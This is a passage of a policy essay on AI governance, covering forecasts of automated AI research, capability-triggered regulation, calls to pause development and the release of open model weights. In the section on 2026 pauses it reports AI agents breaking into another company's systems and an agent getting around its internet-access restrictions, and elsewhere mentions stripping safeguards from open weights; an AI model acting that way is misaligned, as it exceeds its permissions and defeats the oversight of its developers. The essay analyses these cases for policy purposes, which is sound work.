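where λ describes how much extra researchers add to progress, and β how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. Once AI does all the research, better software means more or better researchers, so they let E grow in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, each improvement speeds up the next. If it is smaller, progress fades.

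They take average values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β from historical data on three areas of AI research. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

The result is fragile. In two of the three areas, the 90% interval for the ratio λ/β extends below 1, where progress would fade. The calculation also leaves out shortages of computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and training runs that take three months or more. The 17 months begin at full automation, which may not arrive at the same time as AI that can do months-long projects. The authors do not predict late 2029, the date given by adding 17 months to mid-2028.

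Clark (2026), one of the 22, gave his own estimate in *Import AI 455*. He put the chance at over 60% that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. As with the probability of catastrophe, the percentage came from an individual and not from the joint paper, which was published four months later.

### Other current forecasts

The earliest prominent forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, known for its scenario *AI 2027*. Its members revised their dates in November 2026, after METR had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research. METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but called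 this share very uncertain (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). It also warned that the scores cover tasks that are easy to verify and could exaggerate the real improvement.

thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, quotes Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, whose median date for a "Superhuman AI Researcher" moved from about 2030 to 2027. The group's dates had already moved in both directions. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. A few months later, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo brought his median for that milestone forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. A legislator who had written one of these years into a law would soon have had to amend it.

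Other forecasters expect a longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. In July, Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions, had median forecasts based on about 1,800 to 1,900 people per question. These forecasts differ in the events and conditions they cover as much as in their dates.

| Forecaster | Event | Condition | Forecast |
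|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, quoted by thezvi | AI that can take over AI research | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, quoted by thezvi | AI that can automate all white-collar work | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Clark | AI that could plausibly build its successor without people | None stated | Over 60% by end of 2028 |
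| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI that passes a set of mostly text-based tests | None | Median August 2028 |
| Metaculus | General AI that passes harder tests, including the assembly of a model car | None | Median October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Most panellists agree before 2100 that it exists | Median 2050 |

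Differing definitions explain part of the spread. Metaculus users expect to wait four more years for a system that must also handle physical objects. But the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute use similar white-collar milestones, and their dates are more than twenty years apart. The institute's 2050 date also assumes that the event happens this century, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Combining the two answers gives only about a 40% chance by 2050. The institute's panel answered before METR's November report, so some members may since have moved toward the earlier dates.

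A large group of scientists that included both camps could not have agreed on a year. It could have published the range, as with probabilities, but a legislator can't tell from a range of 2027 to 2050 when a law should take effect.

### How a capability trigger works

Bengio and colleagues want policies that are feasible "despite disagreement and uncertainty about AI timelines". The capability triggers they propose work in four steps.

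1. Regulators name a dangerous capability, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks without human help.
2. Developers or outside auditors test new systems for it.
3. If a system has the capability, a duty written in advance takes effect. The possible duties that Bengio and colleagues list include licences, limits on autonomy, security against state-level hackers and a halt to development.
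4. If progress slows, the requirements "relax accordingly".

The paper does not fully explain how slower progress would relax the rules. A model that can break into networks keeps that ability even if later models improve little. In one sense, slow progress relaxes the rules because no system reaches the next threshold, so the stricter duties never apply. Regulators could also lift a duty once defences had caught up, which fits the paper's statement that restrictions should last "until adequate protections are ready". They would then need to test the protections as well as the model's capabilities, and the paper does not describe such a test.

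Leaving out a calendar date has a considerable political advantage. People who expect dangerous systems in 2027 and people who expect them in 2050 can vote for the same law, since both believe its expensive duties will start when they become necessary. If the law set a date, one group would have to accept a rule that seemed far too late or far too early.

### How triggers fail

Tests can reveal a capability but cannot rule it out, so the second step can fail unnoticed. Bengio and colleagues therefore ask for "large safety margins", meaning that the duty should start well below the dangerous level. How large the margin should be depends partly on how fast progress is. Between twice-yearly tests, task length would grow 2.8-fold if it doubled every four months and 1.8-fold if it doubled every seven. If the faster trend held, a regulator who had assumed the slower one could set a margin that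 looked generous and still find that a system had passed the dangerous level before the next test.

Regulators may also test the wrong systems. Chan and colleagues point out that companies first use new systems internally for research, and that current reporting laws either don't adequately cover this use or don't specify what to report. METR's investigation supports their concern. Infobae reports that Anthropic had published an estimate that its progress was 1.7 times as fast as before, and that METR arrived at a higher figure because it included unreleased models. A trigger that applied only to product releases would have missed those models.

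Even with good measurements, people may dispute whether a system has crossed a threshold. One threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, is "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied to METR's report that many of its conclusions matched his own. But he did not say whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, and promised the company's own analysis in the coming weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

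METR's uncertainty makes such a dispute hard to settle. Infobae reports that METR's overall range for the acceleration is 1.3 to 3 times. If a rule set the threshold at twofold, METR's investigators could not say with confidence whether Anthropic had reached it, even after months of access to internal data. Outsiders know even less, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. McCandlish acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

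In an earlier dispute of this kind, Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and concluded that the report did not adequately support it. Under a voluntary framework, the developer can still act on its own reading. A legal trigger would need an official with the authority to decide and a default that applies while the evidence remains unclear. Bengio and colleagues supply that default by putting the burden of proof on developers.

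### The time it takes to prepare

A trigger also works only if somebody is ready to enforce the duty. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but the European Commission's powers to enforce its rules on general-purpose models began only in August 2026. How much AI can change in those 24 months depends on the doubling time.

The doubling-time estimates come from the same METR measurements. *METR Time Horizons* gives seven months as METR's original figure and about 3.5 months for models released in 2024 and 2025. METR had earlier suggested three to five months for the period since 2024, a range with a midpoint of four, but it had only six data points. If task length doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) over t months.

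| Doubling time | Growth over 24 months | A task of one working day becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 11-fold | 11 working days |
| 4 months | 64-fold | 64 working days |
| 3.5 months | 116-fold | 116 working days |
| 3 months | 256-fold | 256 working days |

If a regulator planned for the length of tasks AI systems can handle to double every seven months, and it doubled every four, then after two years systems would handle tasks about six times as long as expected. If it doubled every three months, the tasks would be about 24 times as long as expected.

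These figures are less certain than the arithmetic makes them look. METR's tasks come largely from software and have clear criteria for success, and a model has to succeed only half the time. Performance on the longest tasks is also the hardest to measure. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the doubling time in 2025 at roughly 3.5 months but calls the measurement behind a large jump in early 2026 unreliable. A 64-fold increase in task length also doesn't make a system 64 times as dangerous, since some harms may require only a short task and others may depend on access to laboratories or money.

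The European example is also imperfect, because the Commission was active during the two years and developers' duties began in August 2025, a year before the enforcement powers. But the Commission had proposed the law in April 2021, so the whole process took more than five years.

The same arithmetic shows how early a trigger must come if it is also the signal to start building an institution. Suppose, for illustration, that systems become dangerous when they can do tasks of one working month, or 160 hours, and that a regulator needs 24 months to get ready. If task length doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold in that time, so the signal has to come when systems can do tasks of 2.5 hours. If it doubles every seven months, the signal can come at about 15 hours. Both levels look harmless, but the best systems have passed 2.5 hours and may have passed 15, if they can do research tasks that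 take experts hours to days.

A trigger doesn't remove the need for a forecast when preparation takes time. Whoever sets the threshold has to guess how long after the warning the danger will arrive, and this guess brings back the disagreement about timelines that the trigger was supposed to avoid.

Both groups of scientists partly answer this objection by separating preparation from use. Bengio and colleagues say governments should build the capacity to license or halt development "now", but decide whether to use it based on what systems can do. Chan and colleagues likewise want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges. They warn that legal, institutional and physical safeguards "can take years to establish". The *Science* paper needs no date other than "now" for measures that are modest enough to justify even if dangerous systems are decades away.

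### Which decisions need a date

A regulator can use a capability trigger to decide what to do with a particular system, provided that the tests, officials and legal powers already exist. Within days of a test result, it can refuse a licence, demand better security or restrict the model's access to the internet. It can make these decisions without a view on whether such a model was due in 2027 or 2050.

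Decisions about slow preparations often require only a rough estimate of timing. Suppose an emergency system takes five years to build. A government that delays the start by one year saves c, but it will be unprepared if the danger arrives in the sixth year from now. If being unprepared would do harm H, and the danger has probability q of arriving in that year, waiting is worthwhile only if c is greater than qH. If H is a thousand times c, the government should wait only if q is below 0.1%. Many people whose median estimate for the danger's arrival is 2050 would give a single year in the early 2030s a higher probability than that, so they should agree to start at once.

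Timing matters more when a government has to choose between slow and fast measures. A ten-year programme to train safety researchers makes sense if the expert panel's median of 2050 is about right. If AI takes over AI research in 2027, few of the students will have graduated, and the money would have been better spent on monitoring tools that engineers could install within months. A trigger cannot help with this choice, because the programme would have to start ten years before the trigger operates.

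Defence against biological attacks requires both kinds of decision. Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but viruses spread by themselves, while people have to make, distribute and administer vaccines. If a test shows that a model can help design a dangerous virus, a regulator can block the model's release that week. But a health ministry has to decide years in advance how many vaccine factories to build for the same threat, so it needs at least a rough probability that the threat will arrive in each of the coming years.

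## Whether development should pause

The most drastic duty that a capability trigger could impose on a developer is to stop. None of the scientists' joint documents calls for an immediate pause. In the *Science* paper, Bengio and colleagues say governments should be ready to halt development if AI systems become dangerous enough, but they give no view on whether that has happened or will.

### The halt clause

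Bengio and colleagues write that governments "must be prepared" to halt the development and deployment of exceptionally capable systems "in response to worrying capabilities". The halt would last until "adequate protections" are ready. Their example is an autonomous system that could get around human control. Their immediate aim is for governments to have the laws, staff and technical means to stop a project.

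The word "worrying" is vague because the paper doesn't tie it to any capability or level. A passage on auditing lists abilities that outside inspectors should look for in new models, including self-replication, large-scale persuasion, breaking into computer systems and making pandemic pathogens widely accessible. If the paper had tied the halt to that list, a regulator would at least know what to test for. The regulator would still have to decide what level of ability should trigger the halt, since "breaking into computer systems" could mean a badly secured website or a power grid.

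The authors would want "extreme governance measures" if safety remains too difficult. These may include a halt, although they don't say so. They already recommend audits, liability and licensing for less desperate circumstances, so it is hard to see what else they could mean. They also admit that they don't know whether technical work can solve the safety problems in time.

The Singapore Consensus takes no position on a halt because policy is outside its scope. Tegmark and colleagues want researchers to develop risk thresholds, measured levels of danger at which a developer must act, and they think rival companies would gain from sharing them. A government could base a halt on such thresholds, but both editions leave others to decide whether crossing one should stop development.

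The *Science* paper recommends that governments have the power to halt AI development, but it offers no guidance on whether they should use it.

### What a usable call must specify

"Pause" can mean anything from one company postponing a product to a worldwide ban. A government or company can act on a call for a pause only if the call specifies five things.

1. What stops. Training larger models, releasing them, using them inside the company and researching better algorithms are separate activities, and a pause may cover any of them.
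2. What triggers it. The pause may begin at once, on a date, or when a test finds a stated capability.
3. How long it lasts. A company can absorb a stop of a few weeks, but a stop of several years would change what it builds and whom it employs.
4. Who verifies it. A developer that stops wants to know that its competitors have stopped too.
5. What ends it. Unless a fixed period simply runs out, someone needs a test for resuming, or the pause will turn into a ban or lapse when attention moves elsewhere.

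How much a pause achieves can depend on what it stops. Bengio and colleagues report that investment in training grows three-fold a year, the cost-effectiveness of chips 1.4-fold and the efficiency of algorithms 2.5-fold. Together, these rates multiply effective computing power by about 10.5 a year. If a six-month pause froze training and its budgets while work on chips and algorithms continued, the same budget would buy √(1.4 × 2.5), or about 1.9 times, as much effective computing power when training resumed. Without the pause, developers would have reached that level after 3.2 months, so the pause would delay them by only 2.8 months.

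If companies save the unspent money for the restart, the delay shrinks further. The calculation probably overstates the rebound, because researchers need training runs to test new algorithms. Safety researchers would also have a full six months to study models that weren't changing. Still, a six-month delay would require stopping more than training.

### Five texts compared

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. Its signatories asked AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, an announcement by Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded.

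This remains the most concrete demand of its kind, since it specified what to pause, when to start and a minimum length. But the signatories didn't say how to measure a model's power, so a lab could have trained a smaller model with better methods and claimed to comply. They asked for a verifiable pause but didn't say who would verify it. They also hoped that labs would use the time to agree on shared safety rules, but didn't say what should happen if six months passed without agreement. No major lab announced that it would take part.

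The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, 2025) is closer to a demand for permanent prohibitions. More than 300 prominent signatories urge governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. The organisers endorse no particular line and leave the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats. Some of their examples would stop development itself, such as a ban on systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. The organisers are more specific about verification than the other campaigns. National regulators would license and audit advanced systems, and an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency could check compliance.

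By the end of July 2026, five months before the deadline, the organisers had involved diplomats from more than twenty countries and held six workshops in five countries. They reported no agreement between governments. They had suggested that states endorse initial red lines at the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026, but the only progress they list from there is a workshop. Even their own timetable falls short of the demand, because it has a United Nations resolution or joint ministerial statement opening treaty negotiations by the end of 2026, and such negotiations usually take years.

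The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The signatories, more than 71,000 by July 2026, want the prohibition to last at least until there is both broad scientific consensus that such AI will be developed safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. They don't say who would enforce the prohibition or which current projects it would cover.

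In the 2025 post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger thezvi read the statement as forbidding only actions with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. He thought a reasonable version of such a ban would not pause AI development or much affect it for the next few years. If AI takes over AI research in 2027 or 2028, as several forecasters now expect, even a ban this narrow would soon cover the leading companies' main projects.

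Lifting the prohibition depends on scientists agreeing on safety. A panel like the one behind the International AI Safety Report would be an obvious body to declare that agreement, but the panel has so far declined to make that kind of judgement. The report currently says that expert opinion on loss of control "varies greatly", and it avoids policy recommendations.

In "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies write that society "may need the option to buy time" (full text in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Developing these tools would not itself stop any development. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Fortune (2026) called its wording "notably careful and slightly vague".

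In May 2024, Bengio and colleagues wanted governments to start building "now" the capacity to halt AI development. More than two years later, people who build AI systems wrote that the world still lacked the means to slow AI development.

| Text | What stops | Trigger | Length | Verifier | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Science* paper, 2024 | Development and deployment of exceptionally capable systems | "Worrying capabilities", undefined | Open | None named for the halt | "Adequate protections", undefined |
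| *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Immediate | At least six months | None named | Unclear after six months |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, 2025 | Uses and behaviours still to be negotiated | Entry into force of an agreement | Permanent | National regulators and an international body, as a suggestion | Nothing |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Immediate | Open | None named | Scientific consensus and public support, with no measure of either |
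| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | Nothing yet | None | None | Tools still to be developed | None |

### Which authors signed

The 25 people who wrote the *Science* paper can also sign other texts, and their signatures give some evidence of whether the paper's restraint reflects their beliefs.

| Statement | Authors known to have signed |
|---|---|
| *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, 2023 | At least 3: Bengio, Harari, Russell |
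| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, 2025 | At least 10: Bengio, Hadfield, Harari, Hinton, Mindermann, Russell, Song, Xue, Yao, Zhang |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, 2025 | At least 5: Bengio, Hinton, Russell, Yao, Zhang |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | At least 2: Dragan, Song |

These are minimum counts. The Red Lines website shows only about 65 of its signatories. For *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) copied a list of 1,134 signatories on 28 July, 267 of them anonymous. The names for the 2023 letter come from Mila and from Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs*, which singled out well-known signatories. For the superintelligence statement, the Future of Life Institute's newsletter named four of the five, and Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* named the fifth, Zhang.

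At least six of the *Science* paper's 25 co-authors have signed a demand to stop either large training runs or the development of superintelligence. Bengio, Harari and Russell did so in March 2023, seven months before the paper's preprint appeared, so a lack of conviction is a poor explanation for why they then put their names to a paper without that demand. A joint paper can go only as far as its most reluctant author will accept, and these three may have preferred a milder text with 24 co-authors to a stronger one with fewer.

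The lists are much weaker evidence about the views of the other 19. Some may oppose a halt, and others may dislike open letters. Kahneman died in March 2024, before three of the four statements existed. Hinton, Yao and Zhang may have changed their minds between the *Science* paper and the statement of October 2025. "Pacing the Frontier" was open only to employees of AI companies, which excluded most of the authors, though Anca Dragan now works at Google and Dawn Song at Meta.

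Signing a document is also weaker evidence of agreement with it than writing it. In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), the organisers conceded that not all signatories fully agreed with them, and that the list at first included some false names, added maliciously before the official launch.

### Two moratoriums in biology

The 2023 letter, which EMSNow reprints in *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training*, ends with the argument that society has paused other potentially catastrophic technologies and can do so again. In *Science*, biologists have twice asked for a similar pause.

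In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. In July 1974, Paul Berg, David Baltimore and nine colleagues responded with a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, in which they asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins. The second would join DNA from tumour-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself, such as the small rings found in bacteria. For experiments with other animal DNA, they asked only that researchers weigh the plans carefully.

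Berg and his colleagues had hardly any data. They acknowledged that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk", and they gave no probability of an accident. They still specified which work should stop and asked for it to stop immediately. The deferral would last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to keep the new molecules from spreading. They didn't say who would check compliance, but they called for an international meeting early the next year, which set a time for revisiting the question.

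About 140 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. The moratorium had lasted seven months, and researchers appear to have respected it. Those at the meeting replaced it with graded rules, under which riskier experiments needed stricter laboratory containment. They also recommended using bacteria weakened so that they could not survive outside the laboratory, and they kept a few kinds of experiment off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines on this model for the research it funded, and later relaxed them as experience suggested the early fears had been too great.

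The more recent case concerns mirror bacteria, which do not exist. Proteins in living things consist of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala, who had earlier worked towards a mirror cell, and 37 colleagues warned that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that its natural predators might be unable to consume it. It could then spread largely unchecked through people, animals and plants. They concluded that nobody should create mirror life unless compelling evidence emerges that it would not pose extraordinary dangers. They also asked funders not to support work towards creating it, although they thought the ability to do so was at least a decade away.

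The mirror life paper appeared in the same journal as the AI paper seven months later. It had more authors, and the danger it described was equally uncertain. Scientists can therefore use a short, multi-author policy article to say that something should not be built. The need for agreement among authors could still explain the AI paper's restraint, but that would leave open why biologists found agreement easier.

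One reason is that Berg and his co-signatories were asking themselves to stop. They included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the technique of cloning DNA in bacteria the year before. Public funders paid for most of the work and could refuse money to anyone who ignored the request. The *Science* paper had 25 authors, mostly university researchers, whereas private companies train the most advanced AI models with their own capital. If all 25 had stopped work in 2024, the largest training runs would have continued.

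The commercial stakes were also much lower. Stanford University applied for a patent on the cloning technique in November 1974, but Boyer co-founded Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies, only in 1976, when the rules were nearly in place. There is no market for mirror bacteria, and the limits Adamala and her colleagues proposed exclude the more promising work on individual mirror molecules, some of which might become medicines. AI companies already sell products to a large part of the world, and investors have funded the next models in advance. A pause in training would not affect existing products, but it would threaten the revenue those investors expect.

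Bengio and colleagues describe the frontier of AI as a few systems trained on billion-dollar supercomputers, and a few companies would be easier to monitor than thousands of biology laboratories. The harder problem is how much each company could gain by continuing while the others stopped. A biologist who broke the 1974 moratorium could have gained a few months' lead over colleagues and angered them. An AI company that kept training might win the market, and its government might welcome the advantage over other countries.

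### The pauses of 2026

AI companies have nevertheless interrupted their own work. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. At the end of August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced another pause, covering training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI did so because an agent had got around restrictions on its internet access.

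So a leading company can stop training and start again without collapsing, which is useful evidence against the claim, sometimes made by critics of a pause, that any interruption is commercially impossible. But each company decided for itself what to stop and when to resume, and no rival had to follow. A company that stops for a few weeks also falls behind much less than one that stops for six months or more. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" from several competing companies accept that none of them can realistically slow down alone.

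The reason for stopping also matters. These pauses followed security failures, where engineers can look for the fault, repair it and resume. If a company stopped because its model had become too capable, there might be no fault to repair. The company would have to wait for advances in safety research or better protection elsewhere, and nobody could say how long that would take.

Governments have also gone some way towards what Bengio and colleagues asked for, in effect halting deployment when they found certain capabilities worrying. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials found capabilities similar to those behind the Anthropic restrictions. These measures limited who could use finished models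 but did not require the companies to stop developing new ones.

### Waiting for the condition

Supporters of a conditional position argue first that people with different views can support it. thezvi points out that someone can sign "Pacing the Frontier" without believing that it is time to intervene or holding any particular view of the risks. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. By one count, about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff signed. A demand to stop immediately would have lost many of them. One signatory from OpenAI said he did not favour stopping. Another signatory, Dean Ball, did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one.

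Another argument is that a pause may achieve more if it comes later. A commentator whom thezvi quotes thinks that pausing for a year at GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, would have changed nothing. He says AI agents now speed up the best safety researchers so much that an extra six months might decide the outcome. If the public will tolerate only one long pause, it would be a mistake to use it early. A pause imposed before anyone can verify compliance would also reward whoever cheats. This was part of why thezvi opposed a forced slowdown before the Hugging Face attack, when the available tools were poor.

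Advocates of a halt reply that such conditions let everyone postpone the decision indefinitely. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, makes a similar criticism of "Pacing the Frontier". He considers "may need" a weasel phrase, and objects that readers can take "emerging risks" to mean today's security breaches, while some signatories have in mind machines that displace humanity. He says experts are divided between those who put the chance that AI will destroy civilisation at 2–20% and those who put it above 90%. If engineers disagreed in that way about a bridge, he says, the authorities would close it at once. The comparison leaves out competition, since a developer that pauses may lose ground to rivals, but it does challenge the assumption that disagreement is a reason to carry on.

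The objection applies with more force to the *Science* paper, which leaves "worrying" undefined, so people can treat each new ability as tolerable once they have lived with it for a few months. Nobody has the task of declaring the condition met, and those who could do so have reasons to hesitate. A company would lose revenue, a government would fear for its position against rivals, and scientists might fear for their credibility. Since the paper appeared, AI agents have broken into another company's systems. thezvi responded that the world was at or near a critical point, while "Pacing the Frontier" asked for preparations. Both responses are compatible with the halt clause, which suggests that the clause rules out little.

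The halt clause is flawed more by its vagueness and its default than by having a condition. Adamala and her colleagues also made their advice conditional, but they kept the work off limits until someone produces evidence of safety, whereas the halt clause lets development continue until someone establishes danger. Berg and his colleagues were no more certain than the AI scientists, and they prevented indefinite delay by asking for a meeting within months. A comparable clause for AI might halt work on any model that can copy itself to outside servers without help, let a named regulator decide whether a model can do so, and require a review after six months. Some of the 25 authors might have refused to sign it.

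Elsewhere in the same paper, Bengio and colleagues come close to that stricter default. They want developers to prove with a safety case that their plans keep risk within acceptable limits. If a government set those limits and a regulator enforced the requirement from the start of development, a project could not proceed until the regulator accepted its safety case, which would amount to a pause on that system.

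## Whether model weights should be released

Unlike pausing a project, publishing a model's weights (its trained parameters) cannot be undone. The International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus both discuss the dangers of open-weight models in some detail, but neither sets a level of danger above which a developer should keep the weights private. The *Science* paper does not discuss releasing weights.

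### What publication changes

The 2026 International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) sets out a scale of how much access developers give outsiders to a model. At one end, nobody outside the company can use the model. Further along, users can talk to it through an app, connect their own software to it, or train it further on the company's servers. In all these cases the company still runs the model. Once the company publishes the weights, users can run the model on their own machines. Few developers also publish their training code and data, so "open-weight" is usually a more accurate term than "open source".

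Websites that host models can delete a dangerous one, which stops many casual users. But anyone who has already downloaded a copy can keep it, change it and share it. The developer also can't reliably fix flaws it discovers later, because it can't make users install a new version. Limiting downloads to approved people offers little protection. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) cites Meta's release of its first LLaMA model in March 2023 as evidence that such limits are hard to enforce. Meta meant the weights for researchers, but they soon spread to the public.

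Releasing the weights also weakens safeguards. A company that runs its own model can train it to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that check the questions and answers. Someone who has the weights can leave out the filters and train the model to stop refusing. Most users have neither the skill nor the motive to do this, but a catastrophe may require only a few people with both. The company also can't see what people ask the model to do on their own computers, so it can't ban an abusive user or warn the police.

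Closed models are not secure either. The second edition of the Singapore Consensus cites a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 commercial systems. With a closed model, though, the company can fix such a gap once it learns of it, and companies' efforts have made these attacks considerably harder.

The benefits of publication come from the same loss of control. Kapoor and colleagues point out that scientists can't repeat an experiment if a company has retired the model they used, and that some research requires a model without safety filters. Hospitals can run an open model on their own computers without sending patient records to anyone. Programmers can adapt it to languages that large companies neglect. Openness also spreads power, since the developer of a closed model alone decides what it may do for its users.

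Some of these benefits are smaller than they appear. Researchers who want to trace a model's bias to its source need the training data as well as the weights. Developers of open models also receive less feedback from users, which makes it harder for them to keep up with closed competitors.

### Release in the scientists' documents

In the *Science* paper, Bengio and colleagues want governments to be ready to require security against state-level hackers and "mandate access controls" for exceptionally capable systems until adequate protections exist. Publishing a model's weights would violate both rules, so they imply a temporary ban on releasing the weights of such systems, although the paper does not state this conclusion.

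Several of their other demands also count against releasing weights. A government can't halt the deployment of a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. A safety case for an open model would have to cover the versions users could create by retraining it, as well as the version the developer tested. Another demand is that developers be liable for harms they could reasonably foresee and prevent. A developer can foresee that someone will remove a published model's safeguards, and could prevent this by keeping the weights private.

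At the other end of the scale, they want regulators to avoid undue bureaucracy for "small, predictable AI models". A reader can infer that developers should be free to publish small models but should not publish exceptionally capable ones. That leaves the hardest decisions about release, which concern the models in between that might help someone carry out a serious attack but could not escape human control.

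The 25 people who signed the *Science* paper may have disagreed about releasing model weights. One of them, Dawn Song, had co-authored the paper by Kapoor and colleagues three months earlier, which found too little evidence to judge how much risk open models add. She might not have signed the *Science* paper if it had opposed publishing weights, but nothing in the text confirms this.

The first Singapore Consensus treats openness as an engineering problem. Tegmark and colleagues want tamper-resistant models, whose safeguards survive attempts to retrain them. They report that the best current techniques are "very limited in their effectiveness" and that brief retraining on harmful data can often undo them. They also recommend research on ways to trace a harmful model to its origin, such as hidden marks in the weights. They don't discuss whether developers should wait for this research to succeed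 before releasing model weights.

The safety of open-weight models is one of the main priorities in the second edition. The contributors write that developers cannot safeguard these models as effectively as closed ones. They recommend better filtering of training data, tests in which researchers retrain a model to cause harm, and stronger defences in society for when prevention fails.

The contributors also distinguish three possible cases. Some models could enable serious misuse if developers released their weights, even with safeguards. Others could hold back science or concentrate power if kept closed. A third group would be dangerous either way. These distinctions could be the basis of a release policy, but the contributors don't explain how to tell which group a model belongs to, or say that developers should keep the first group closed.

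The contributors propose no rule on releasing model weights. One reason may be that they consider the "wide spread" of open-weight models "inevitable". That is true of models already on the internet, but a model still on its developer's servers will spread only if someone publishes or steals it. In their conclusion, the contributors write that technical solutions need "robust policies" to complement them, and they ask policymakers for better reporting by developers.

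The 2026 International AI Safety Report comes closest to taking a position on release. To avoid catastrophic harm, Bengio and colleagues write, developers of open-weight models "should not release models without evaluating risks". The evaluation should include additional tests that account for users retraining the model and removing its protections. The report otherwise avoids policy recommendations, and this condition requires only that developers do the evaluation. A developer could meet it by running every test, and still release a model that the tests showed would help terrorists make a biological weapon.

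### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues argue that an open model should be judged by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what people could already do with closed models or older technology such as web search. Withholding a model that only repeats what anyone can find in a library protects nobody. A summary in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, breaks their method into six steps. The examples here apply it to the worry that a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

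1. Specify the threat. Analysts state who the attackers are and what they currently lack, such as knowledge, materials or laboratory skill.
2. Assess the existing risk. They ask how far the attackers could get without an open model.
3. Assess the existing defences, such as companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA.
4. Present evidence of the marginal risk, for example from an experiment that compares people who have the model with people who don't.
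5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues surveyed research on seven kinds of misuse, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and scams, and found that most past studies did not clearly assess marginal risk. Studies that covered different steps of the risk assessment had reached conclusions that seemed to conflict, which partly explained the disagreement over open models. For most kinds of misuse, they concluded only that the research was insufficient, which is not evidence that open models are safe.

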